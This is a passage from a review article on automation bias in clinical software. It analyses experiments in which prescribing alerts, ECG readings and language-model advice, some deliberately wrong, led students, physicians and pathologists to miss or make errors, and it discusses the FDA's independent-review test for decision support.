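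These results don't show that interruptions are harmless on a ward. The students had no other patients waiting, and they could easily resume a half-finished order because it stayed on the screen. The complex cases were also hardly more difficult than the simple ones, since students without alerts missed 48% of the errors in complex cases and 46% in simple ones.

The interruption also appeared only while a student was viewing drug information. The researchers excluded scenarios in which it never appeared: 36 without alerts, 22 with correct alerts and four with incorrect ones. The interrupted cases therefore probably left out some of the students who checked least.

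### Which reference pages the students opened

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used the software's logs to measure how much the same students had checked. They excluded the interrupted cases, leaving 240 scenarios for each kind of support.

Students spent a smaller share of their time on reference pages when they had alerts. The average was 34% without alerts, 18.2% with correct alerts and 26.6% with incorrect ones. These averages cover only scenarios in which a student opened at least one page, which were about 65% of the total. About a fifth of those scenarios lacked usable timings. Eleven students never opened a page in any scenario.

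The alerts also changed which drugs the students looked up. With correct alerts, they opened the page on the unsafe drug in 44% of scenarios, about as often as without alerts (47%). They saved time mainly by reading less about the other drugs, which were safe. With incorrect alerts, they opened the page on the unsafe drug in only 15% of scenarios, but the page on the safe drug that the software had flagged in 49%. Many students still checked the drug named in the alert. This can expose a false alarm, but it is unlikely to find an error that the software missed.

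Opening the right page helped, but many students made the error anyway.

| Error | Opened the relevant page | Did not open it |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts: prescribed the unsafe drug | 35% | 57% |
| Incorrect alerts: prescribed the unsafe drug | 46% | 83% |
| Incorrect alerts: left out the safe drug | 46% | 83% |

Lyell and colleagues compare this to "looking but not seeing", in which people look at the information they need but don't take it in. Researchers have also found this in aviation and industrial control. Students who avoided errors spent somewhat more of their time reading than those who made them (28.4% compared with 24.7% for omission errors). But students chose how much to read, and more careful students may both read more and catch more errors.

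Fewer look-ups explain only part of the harm. In these scenarios, students missed 47% of the unsafe drugs without alerts and 77% with incorrect alerts. If students with incorrect alerts had opened the right page as often as they did without alerts, and the error rates in the table had stayed the same, they would have missed about 65%. By this rough estimate, fewer look-ups account for 12 percentage points of the 30-point increase. The share could be larger if the students who stopped looking things up were the ones who most needed to. The rest of the increase presumably came from reading less attentively or thinking less about drugs that had no alert.

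A companion analysis from 2018 supports this explanation. Students who made omission errors reported a lower cognitive load (less mental effort) than those who avoided them. If they had missed errors because the task overwhelmed them, they should have reported a higher load. The New York data on overrides fitted overload better, but those clinicians were responding to thousands of alerts a year, while the students saw only a few. The lower load could also be a result of missing the errors, because a student who notices a dangerous drug then has to think about what to do. There was no such difference for commission errors.

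### How often software can be wrong before it does harm

The totals from the experiment can be used to estimate how often the software would have to be wrong before students did better without it. Let *e*₀ be the number of errors without alerts, *e*₁ the number with correct alerts and *e*₂ the number with incorrect alerts. If a share *f* of scenarios has incorrect alerts, the expected number of errors is (1 − *f*)*e*₁ + *f* *e*₂. This equals *e*₀ when

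*f* = (*e*₀ − *e*₁) / (*e*₂ − *e*₁).

For all errors, this is (320 − 132) / (597 − 132), or about 40%. For omission errors alone, it is (159 − 28) / (277 − 28), or about 53%. Both figures are slightly low because more of the interrupted scenarios without alerts were excluded. Adjusting for the number of scenarios raises them to about 45% and 59%.

The software could be wrong so often without increasing omission errors overall because the students were poor at finding errors themselves. Even if they had missed every unsafe drug that the software missed, alerts would have increased omission errors only if more than about 44% of scenarios had incorrect support. This threshold would be lower for a more skilled prescriber. For example, if an experienced physician missed 10% of errors without alerts, 2% with correct alerts and 40% with incorrect ones, the threshold would be 8/38, or about 21%.

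None of these percentages can serve as a safety standard for a hospital, because every scenario contained a real error, whereas most hospital orders are safe. With so many safe orders, false alarms can greatly outnumber missed errors, so the two need to be counted separately.

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 orders, of which 20 are dangerous. The software flags 16 of the 20 and also warns about 50 safe orders. If prescribers behaved like the students, about ten dangerous orders would go through without the software and about four with it, but prescribers would also withhold about 28 more safe drugs because of false alarms. If every error counts equally, the software does more harm than good, even though it misses only 20% of the dangerous orders. If the five or so errors it prevents are potentially fatal and the withheld drugs are mostly laxatives, the software is clearly worth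 having. If some of the withheld drugs are urgent antibiotics, the answer is less clear.

The estimate of 28 is probably much too high for a real hospital. The students accepted most false alarms, while clinicians who see alerts all day usually override most of them. This makes the experiment a poor guide to how often common alerts cause commission errors. It may be a better guide to omission errors, because alert fatigue does not make clinicians more likely to notice a missing alert.

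### General practitioners who answered before seeing the advice

In the doctoral thesis *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) tested 26 general practitioners (GPs) in Britain with an average of 16 years' clinical experience. Each GP read 20 invented cases online, wrote a prescription, saw the software's advice and could then change the prescription. The advice was wrong in 30% of cases.

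The advice raised the share of correct prescriptions across the 520 cases from 50.4% to 58.3%. GPs changed a wrong answer to a right one 68 times and a right answer to a wrong one 27 times. Fifteen of the 26 GPs made at least one change from right to wrong.

Goddard calculates that GPs followed wrong advice in 27 of 156 cases (17.3%). However, that total includes cases where the GP's first answer was already wrong, so there was no right answer to abandon. If about half of the first answers were right, as in the experiment as a whole, GPs gave up about a third of their right answers (27 of 79).

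These GPs were much less likely to make a commission error than the students, but experience was not the only difference between the experiments. The GPs had to decide on a prescription before they saw any advice, so they could not use the software instead of thinking about the case. Goddard's experiment measured whether they kept to their own judgment, while Lyell's also measured whether students formed one. Asking clinicians to answer first might reduce automation bias, but Goddard did not compare this with showing the advice at the start.

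The break-even point is similar in both experiments. If all 68 improvements followed correct advice, correct recommendations fixed 18.7% of prescriptions and wrong ones made 17.3% wrong. The GPs would have prescribed better without the advice once slightly more than half of it was wrong.

Less experienced GPs changed their answers more often. They also made more harmful changes, but that difference was not statistically significant. GPs who trusted this particular software changed more answers too, while trust in decision support in general made no difference. Two of the four GPs who called the advice unreliable still made harmful changes.

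The sample was small and probably unusual. A mailing company sent invitations to 3,005 GPs, of whom 119 opened the email and 23 clicked through to the study. Goddard also had to judge free-text prescriptions as either right or wrong, although GPs can reasonably disagree about the best drug. Three other experts judged a sample of the answers, and their agreement was substantial but not perfect.

### Wrong computer readings of electrocardiograms

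Electrocardiogram (ECG) machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, have printed their own interpretations for decades, so researchers could use them to study automation bias before prescribing alerts became common. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents read an ECG and chose a treatment. Some printouts included a computer reading that wrongly reported acute ischemia, a lack of blood supply to the heart muscle, while the others had no computer reading.

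The wrong reading changed what treatment residents recommended, though it did not significantly change how they interpreted the trace. Of the residents who saw it, 30% recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of the others. Among residents who diagnosed ischemia themselves, the share was 54% with the computer's reading and 25% without. Perhaps the matching reading made them more confident in a diagnosis they would otherwise have treated cautiously.

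A researcher who had asked the residents only for a diagnosis would have concluded that the wrong reading did no harm. Studies of prescribing may also miss part of the effect if they record whether people checked but not what they did next. However, every resident read the same trace, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for another patient.

Real patients have also received the wrong treatment after a false computer reading. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 patients in Swedish primary care whose electrocardiograms the software had labelled with either rhythm disorder. The label was wrong for 89 patients, and physicians failed to correct it for 36 of them. Twelve patients received unnecessary blood thinners.

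The physicians therefore let about 40% of the false diagnoses stand. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of these mistakes the physicians would have made without the software. It also started from the software's diagnoses, so it has no data on rhythm disorders that the software missed.

### Students, nurses and experienced staff

Lyell's participants were students, only 6% of whom had any training in electronic prescribing. The results may apply less to experienced physicians, who would know more of the dangerous combinations by heart and might notice when an alert was missing. But students are a reasonable stand-in for new doctors, who enter many of a hospital's orders, as Baysari's team saw on ward rounds.

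Experience seems to reduce automation bias without removing it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback on X-rays lowered accuracy by 9.6% among students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers. Reading images differs from prescribing, but these results make it unlikely that automation bias affects only students.

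*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) cites an experiment in which 223 physicians and nurses assessed whether moisture had damaged the skin around wounds. Correct AI recommendations raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold, and wrong ones significantly reduced accuracy. Staff who had worked longer were less susceptible to wrong recommendations. The experiment did not test whether nurses stop looking for problems that the software has not mentioned.

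The closest test with pharmacists concerns a different check, whether a filled pill bottle contains the right drug. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, asked 30 US pharmacists to compare photographs of filled bottles with a reference photograph of the right drug. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with help from an AI that was wrong 21% of the time. Half of the pharmacists saw only the AI's judgement of whether the pills' colour, shape and markings matched, while the other half also saw how certain the AI was.

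False alarms misled pharmacists. Pharmacists working alone accepted 94.6% of correctly filled bottles. When the AI wrongly advised rejecting a bottle, pharmacists accepted 81.2% with the basic display and 86.2% with the display that showed the AI's certainty.

The results for omission errors are much less clear. Pharmacists working alone rejected 81.2% of the bottles that contained the wrong drug. When the AI wrongly approved such a bottle, they rejected 76.7% with the basic display and 83.3% with the one that showed uncertainty. Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protected against this kind of bad advice. But each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so the percentages represent 23 and 25 correct decisions out of 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

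Even so, the pharmacists showed no sign of the large increase in omission errors that Lyell's team found among students. One likely reason is that pharmacists could compare the bottle at a glance with the reference photograph already on the screen, while students had to open and read a page about each drug. Pharmacists with the basic AI display took no less time than those working alone, which suggests that they kept looking at the photographs.

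Another objection is that Lyell's students had nobody to check their orders, whereas a hospital has pharmacists and nurses who might catch a prescriber's mistake. Their checks would reduce the number of errors that reach patients, though pharmacists and nurses miss errors too. The checks might also make prescribers less careful, as Koppel's house staff described. The simulation may therefore overstate the harm to patients but understate how much prescribers rely on others.

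The effect of not using real patients is harder to assess. The researchers asked students to take the same care as with a real patient, but mistakes had no consequences for them and every participant received two movie vouchers. Low motivation would increase errors both with and without alerts, so it cannot alone explain the difference between the two conditions. It could still exaggerate that difference, because a student who wants to finish quickly has more reason to rely on the software. On the other hand, the students had no time limit and no other patients, while a physician on a busy ward has less time to look things up.

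### Whether it is rational to read less

If the software is usually right, it is sensible for prescribers to check less, because checking everything again wastes time they could spend on something more useful. Suppose that 1% of orders contain a serious error, and that a one-minute look-up in a drug reference finds 40% of these errors. Without software, a prescriber finds one error for every 250 look-ups, or about four hours of reading. If the software already catches 80% of the errors, only about 0.2% of the orders without an alert contain a serious error, and finding one takes about 1,250 look-ups, or 21 hours.

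Tajima gives a formula for a related choice, which is whether to follow the software or one's own judgment. Let *R* be how often a clinician follows the software, *A* how often the software is right and *p* how often the clinician is right alone. The expected error rate is

*R*(1 − *A*) + (1 − *R*)(1 − *p*).

Following the software more often reduces errors whenever *A* is greater than *p*. Lyell's students found only about half of the unsafe drugs without alerts, and the researchers had told them that the software was highly accurate. On that information, they had good reason to rely on it. (Tajima also estimates how accurate software for nurses must be, but the estimates rest on how laypeople used a model that predicted the results of speed dates.)

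The formula covers only the choice between the software and unaided judgment. Clinicians can also look up the drug, which is sometimes quick enough to be worthwhile even when the software is accurate. Each alert named one drug, and the students could open the page on that drug from the alert. In about half of the scenarios with a false alarm, they didn't open it, and in 83% of those cases they left out a safe drug. Saving time is a weaker reason for not checking an alert than for not checking orders without one, where a student would have had to read about every drug on the list.

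Checking less can make sense for each clinician and still harm the hospital. A prescriber and a pharmacist may each be right that one more look-up seldom finds anything, but if both look things up less, there may be nobody checking for the errors that the software misses.

Lyell and colleagues recommend that clinicians check when a drug or condition is unfamiliar, or when they suspect a problem. They call verifying everything impractical and undesirable. Checking selectively is close to the rational strategy, but it works only if clinicians can recognise when they need to check.

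A prescriber who knows that the software checks for drug interactions but not kidney function can skip the interactions and concentrate on kidney function. Lyell's students could not do this because nobody had told them which kinds of error the software checked for. Physicians often don't know either, and what they know can go out of date, as it did when the hospital in Seoul changed its knowledge base.

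Making software more accurate does not fully solve this problem, because people tend to rely more on a more accurate system and become less likely to notice when it fails. Lyell and colleagues also report that training people about automation bias, exposing them to failures and prompting them to verify have had little success, mostly in studies outside health care. Making the check quicker may work better. An alert could display the few lines of the drug reference that support it, so that a prescriber could judge whether it is a false alarm without opening another page. That would not help when the software misses an alert, because it could not identify which lines to show.

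## Advice experiments: can clinicians catch a wrong recommendation from AI?

An alert flags a problem with an order that a prescriber has already chosen. The prescriber can often check it by looking up one fact, such as whether the patient is allergic to penicillin. Advice proposes an answer, such as a diagnosis or treatment, often with reasons or citations, and a clinician has to redo part of the judgment to check it. If software suggests that a rash is psoriasis and cites a correct description of psoriasis, the clinician still has to decide whether this patient has it.

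Researchers test whether clinicians can catch wrong AI recommendations by giving them written cases or images with known answers and recording what they do when the AI is wrong. These experiments don't involve treating patients, so they measure clinicians' judgment rather than harm to patients. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (NIHR Birmingham BRC, 2026) reports a trial with real patients in which clinicians' decisions improved but patients' short-term outcomes did not change significantly.

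### Two measures of reliance

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians from 21 countries who work in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from a system called CORA. CORA searches a dermatology textbook and 72 clinical guidelines and passes the ten most relevant passages to a language model, which chooses an answer and cites its sources. The physicians rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. Their invitations did not mention that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

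The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Of the 46, 37 improved and one did worse.

An average like this can hide how people respond to bad advice, so Chanda and colleagues also used two measures that count only the cases where following the AI would change whether the answer was right:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the clinician changes to the AI's answer when the AI is right.
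- Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that the clinician keeps when the AI is wrong.

Ideally, both scores would be 100%. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. The physicians scored 64.3% (110 of 171) on the first and 64.6% (31 of 48) on the second. They were using some judgment about when to follow CORA, but they still abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. The general practitioners in Goddard's prescribing experiment, who also answered before seeing the advice, abandoned about the same share.

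The other six harmful changes must, by subtraction, have happened when CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer, so wrong advice cannot explain them. Some people apparently change a right answer when they get a chance to reconsider it, whatever the software recommends.

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so physicians who had copied it every time would have done better than the 82.6% they achieved. If they had accepted all of its useful corrections and rejected all of its errors, they would have reached 94%. The case for keeping a physician in charge of the answer depends on this possible improvement from 87.5% to 94%, because a physician who cannot tell good advice from bad adds little to the software's accuracy.

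### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Physicians were much more likely to follow CORA when they thought at least one citation supported its answer. This helped them when CORA was right and misled them when it was wrong.

| Situation | A citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: changed to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
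| AI wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians nearly always resisted a wrong answer when no citation seemed to support it, but when one did, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

A cited passage can be accurate and still not justify the answer. Suppose the software recommends isotretinoin for a pregnant woman with severe acne and cites a guideline passage that describes it as the most effective drug for the condition. Isotretinoin causes birth defects, but the warning may be on another page, so a physician who reads only the cited passage will find that it supports the recommendation. Chanda and colleagues suspect that such passages can be more dangerous than no citation at all, because they make an answer look verifiable.

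The figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions, so one different choice would move either percentage by about four points. The 95% confidence intervals are 79–100% without apparent support and 17–53% with it. They do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but they are wide, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers did not randomize how well the citations supported each answer. Physicians rated that support themselves, after seeing CORA's answer. A physician already persuaded by the answer may have read the cited passage more generously, while one who was sure of a different answer may have looked for flaws in it. The rating would then partly reflect the physician's change of mind rather than cause it. Every answer also came with citations, so the study cannot show whether physicians would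 have resisted more wrong answers if CORA had cited nothing. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle this. It would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only concern the same topic, and would also present answers without passages.

The physicians did not trust CORA too much overall. When they saw no support and only one of the two had the right answer, CORA was right 50 times and the physicians 25 times. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 40 of these 75 decisions, but would have been right in 50 if they had always followed CORA. Their scepticism stopped many errors, but it led them to reject correct advice even more often.

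Always deferring to CORA would be risky outside the experiment, though. The experiment used only questions for which the search had rated its evidence sufficient, less than half of the original set. CORA may be wrong more often on the questions physicians would ask it. Counting right answers also weights all errors equally, although missing a melanoma is much worse than choosing the second-best cream.

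### Planted errors and training in AI literacy

An obvious remedy is to teach clinicians that AI makes mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

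Physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the error-free group.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If those cases contributed nothing to the difference, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that contained them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that looking at the recommendations was optional and only about 70% of participants did so. The effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was therefore probably larger.

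The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by bad advice after a 20-hour course. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether advice with errors in half the cases is worse than no advice.

Planting errors gives researchers enough wrong recommendations to study, but it also affects how much participants trust the software. A physician who notices one bad error may become suspicious of every later recommendation. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues instead established the system's credibility first. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all right and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. This design is closer to how a hospital would come to trust a good product, and it may partly explain why accuracy fell so steeply in that experiment.

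*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later randomized trial, tested a more specific remedy with 72 physicians who had AI training. They again diagnosed six cases with planted errors in three of the recommendations, but this time the advice came from ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, plus a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score averaged ratings from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

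The coloured signal addresses a problem from the prescribing simulation, where Lyell's students could not tell when a check was worthwhile. A red light gives the physician a reason to look harder at one case without having to verify all six. But the trial tested the signal and the general accuracy figure together, so it cannot show which one helped.

The light's reliability also depends on the three models behind it. They may catch a planted error easily because a person invented it and models would be unlikely to make it. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar text may make the same one, and the light would turn green. A hospital would want to test the light on ChatGPT's own mistakes before using it, because a wrong recommendation with a green light could mislead physicians more than one with no light.

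### How pathologists combined their own estimates with the AI's

A clinician can also be misled without accepting the AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Each person assessed 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, the same 20 with an AI estimate. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

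The estimate matters because a genetic test of the tumour may miss a mutation if too few of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. Rosbach and colleagues set the threshold at 25% and counted an estimate as right if it was on the same side as the true value.

The researchers also calculated how far each person moved towards the AI. In its basic form, the measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate).

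A weight of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its figure. For example, a pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of 0.5. If the true figure is 20%, this compromise turns a right decision into a wrong one because 30% is above the threshold, even though the pathologist never accepted the AI's figure. The average was 0.51 on a version of this measure that always lies between 0 and 1.

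In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (7%), people changed from right to wrong in line with the AI, while they changed from wrong to right in only 29. Yet their estimates became more accurate on average, with the typical error falling from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no time pressure. This is possible because an estimate that moves from 70% to 60% may be more accurate without affecting any decision, while a small move near 25% can reverse one. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that AI generally improved performance, but it did slightly more harm than good when assessments are judged as right or wrong, which is the measure closest to a clinical decision.

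The AI made substantial errors on about half of the images. Some of the 67 changes would probably have happened without AI advice, because people's estimates vary from one sitting to the next. Nobody assessed the images twice without AI to measure this variation.

The 7% can't be compared directly with the 35% of right answers that Chanda's physicians gave up, because the two figures have different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. The same calculation for Chanda's physicians gives 17 of 736, or 2.3%. The 35% shows how well physicians resist wrong advice, while the 2.3% shows how often a wrong change happens in practice. A hospital needs both measures, since a very accurate system could have a low overall rate of wrong changes even if clinicians caught none of its errors.

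There were 19 harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it, which is too few to rule out an effect of time pressure on their frequency. The changes made under time pressure were more serious, with an average error of 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4. People also gave the AI more weight when they were hurried, while more experienced staff gave it less weight. A countdown on a single image is a crude substitute for the pressure of a long list of waiting samples.

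Better software makes these effects harder to study. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted observations (2.3%), while pathologists corrected 477 wrong diagnoses with its help. These results are a strong argument for using such a system, but at that error rate a pathologist would see a wrong suggestion in about one in 44 cases and would get little practice in recognising one.

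### Whether explanations help clinicians find errors

In an early test, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians written cases with advice from a systematically biased model, and the advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy. Developers have long hoped that explanations would let clinicians spot bad advice, but visual explanations did not eliminate the effect, as Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Consilium*. They also cite a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses, although the explanations contained errors.

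Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model, made radiologists defer faster to both right and wrong diagnoses. In another study, people said they trusted an answer more when it had citations, even randomly chosen ones. The participants were not medical experts, and the researchers asked about their trust but did not test their decisions.

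A larger experiment found a benefit from one kind of explanation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from text and scans. One group had no AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis.

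| Format | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | Matched the AI's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Where the table gives a range, the lower figure is for cases with a correct explanation and the higher figure is for cases with a wrong one. For the ranked list, the figures are for the top diagnosis.

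Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists who saw the reasoning matched a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75% for the single diagnosis), so part of the gain may have come from better advice. The gain remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was right, but not when they considered only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The reasoning may have helped mainly by convincing radiologists to accept correct diagnoses.

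The high figures for the ranked list are surprising, because a list ought to remind people of alternatives. Five plausible diagnoses may make the software look thorough, so the radiologist feels that someone has already considered them. But the radiologists did not record an answer before they saw the AI's, and some would have made the same mistake alone. A hard case that misleads GPT-4 may also mislead a person.

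Much of the benefit of AI advice may come from the reference material behind it. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 250 Chinese physicians' treatment plans in three conditions. The plans averaged 53.4 points out of 100 without help, 61.1 when physicians could consult retrieved references, and 66.3 when they had advice from an AI system that used the same knowledge base. References alone therefore provided about 60% of the improvement seen with AI advice.

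Chanda's experiment lacked this comparison because physicians saw the AI's answer and its sources together. The comparison suggests a cautious design in which software finds the relevant passages and leaves the answer to the clinician. Such a system can still retrieve the wrong page, but it does not propose a conclusion that the page then seems to support. In Wang's study, plans made this way scored about five points lower on how fully they covered what experts thought they should contain. The score did not measure whether patients would do better, and the researchers did not test how physicians responded to wrong advice.

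### Answering before seeing the advice

Only some of these experiments, such as Goddard's, had clinicians commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which is one reason the results are hard to compare.

| Study | Unaided answer first? | Source of the errors | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | Yes, immediately before | The AI's own | Gave up 17 of 48 right answers |
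| Rosbach and colleagues | Yes, two weeks before | The AI's own | 38 of 560 assessments went from right to wrong |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | No | Planted in half the cases | Scores 14 points lower across all cases |
| Spitzer and colleagues | No | The AI's own | Matched 25–80% of wrong diagnoses, depending on format |

None of these four compared answering first with seeing the advice first, but *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) did. The trial randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see the AI's opinion either before or after working on a case themselves. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse the case independently, compare its view with the physician's and comment on the differences.

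Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did better than the 75% that the second group had scored with ordinary reference sources before seeing the AI. The group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than the other group on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient most.

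This result may not be evidence against answering first, because the AI was often right and the researchers planted no errors. When advice is good, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their scores. The trial also gives some indication of the harm from consulting the AI. Among physicians who answered first, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12 (8%), nearly always by one point out of four.

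Everett and colleagues also found that the AI can be less independent when physicians answer first. Physicians in that group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in comparable cases where the AI had not been given a physician's answer. This happened even though the system was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's input.

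The result resembles a nurse's primed double-check. A physician may feel more confident when the AI agrees, but the agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems because the AI has partly repeated what the physician wrote. A developer could avoid this by having the software complete its analysis before it receives the physician's answer, then compare the two.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice also takes time that clinicians may not have. In the trial, cases took 688 seconds when the physician went first and 631 seconds when the AI did, but the difference was not significant. A live consultation may offer no natural moment to stop and record an answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested advice that arrives while the physician is with the patient. Physicians included the right diagnosis in their top three in 75% of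 consultations with the AI and 65% without it. Asking them to answer first might lose some of that benefit, or might only delay it by a minute. Researchers would have to randomize the order and include wrong advice to find out whether answering first also protects patients.

### Loss of unaided skill

All of these experiments assume that clinicians have their own opinion to compare with the AI's. If they lose skill by relying on AI, they will be less able to recognise a wrong recommendation and will do worse when the system is unavailable.

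*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. Experienced endoscopists working without the software found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

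The fall is large enough to matter, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex. But the study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. The centres carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully, or the additional patients may have been less likely to have adenomas.

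The results with AI are a reason to take these alternatives seriously. Endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is below the earlier rate of 28.4% without AI. If the software helps endoscopists find growths, as its makers intend, the rate should have risen unless the patients or the working conditions had changed. However, patients examined without AI in the second period still had the lowest rate.

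Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time for endoscopists who have done thousands of examinations to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark growths and searched less actively on days without it. Regular practice without AI might reverse that habit more easily than a loss of knowledge. A stronger study would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI, then test both groups without it on similar patients. It would also need to follow trainees, who might never acquire the skill.

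### The legal test of independent review

The US exemption for decision support applies only if clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation. FDA's guidance explains how developers can meet this condition, for example by describing in plain language how the software works and what data it is based on, and by pointing out missing patient information.

The test does not cover all the software in these experiments, because the law excludes programs that analyse medical images. Tools for pathology slides, mammograms or colonoscopy therefore remain medical devices, however clear their explanations are. Software like CORA, which answers written questions and cites guidelines, is much closer to what the exemption describes.

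CORA's physicians were very well placed to review the basis of its answers because they had answered the question themselves, the relevant sentences were highlighted, and they had to rate every source before continuing. Few clinicians on a busy ward would review a recommendation so thoroughly. Yet CORA's physicians still abandoned 15 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Clinicians can therefore be unlikely to find an error even when software gives them everything they need for an independent review. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) similarly warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently.

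The reasons a language model gives may not be the real basis for its answer. Bokov and colleagues cite research in which step-by-step explanations justified a model's answer after the fact and left out the information that had determined it. A physician who judges the stated reasons to be sound still cannot be sure that the model used them.

In its 2022 guidance, FDA reasoned that people are more likely to over-rely on a single answer than on a list. Its 2026 guidance is more lenient towards a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. In Spitzer's experiment, the radiologists with a ranked list were the most likely to give the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. That was one experiment with scans, which fall outside the exemption, but it gives some reason to doubt that a list protects clinicians from over-reliance.

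There is a fair case for the exemption, although it does not show that a clinician who can review a recommendation is a reliable safeguard. The test was arguably meant only to separate software that informs a decision from software that makes one, and regulators need a rule that they can apply by looking at the product. The physicians in Chanda's study also did much better with CORA than without it, so a stricter rule that delayed such tools could do patients more harm than good.

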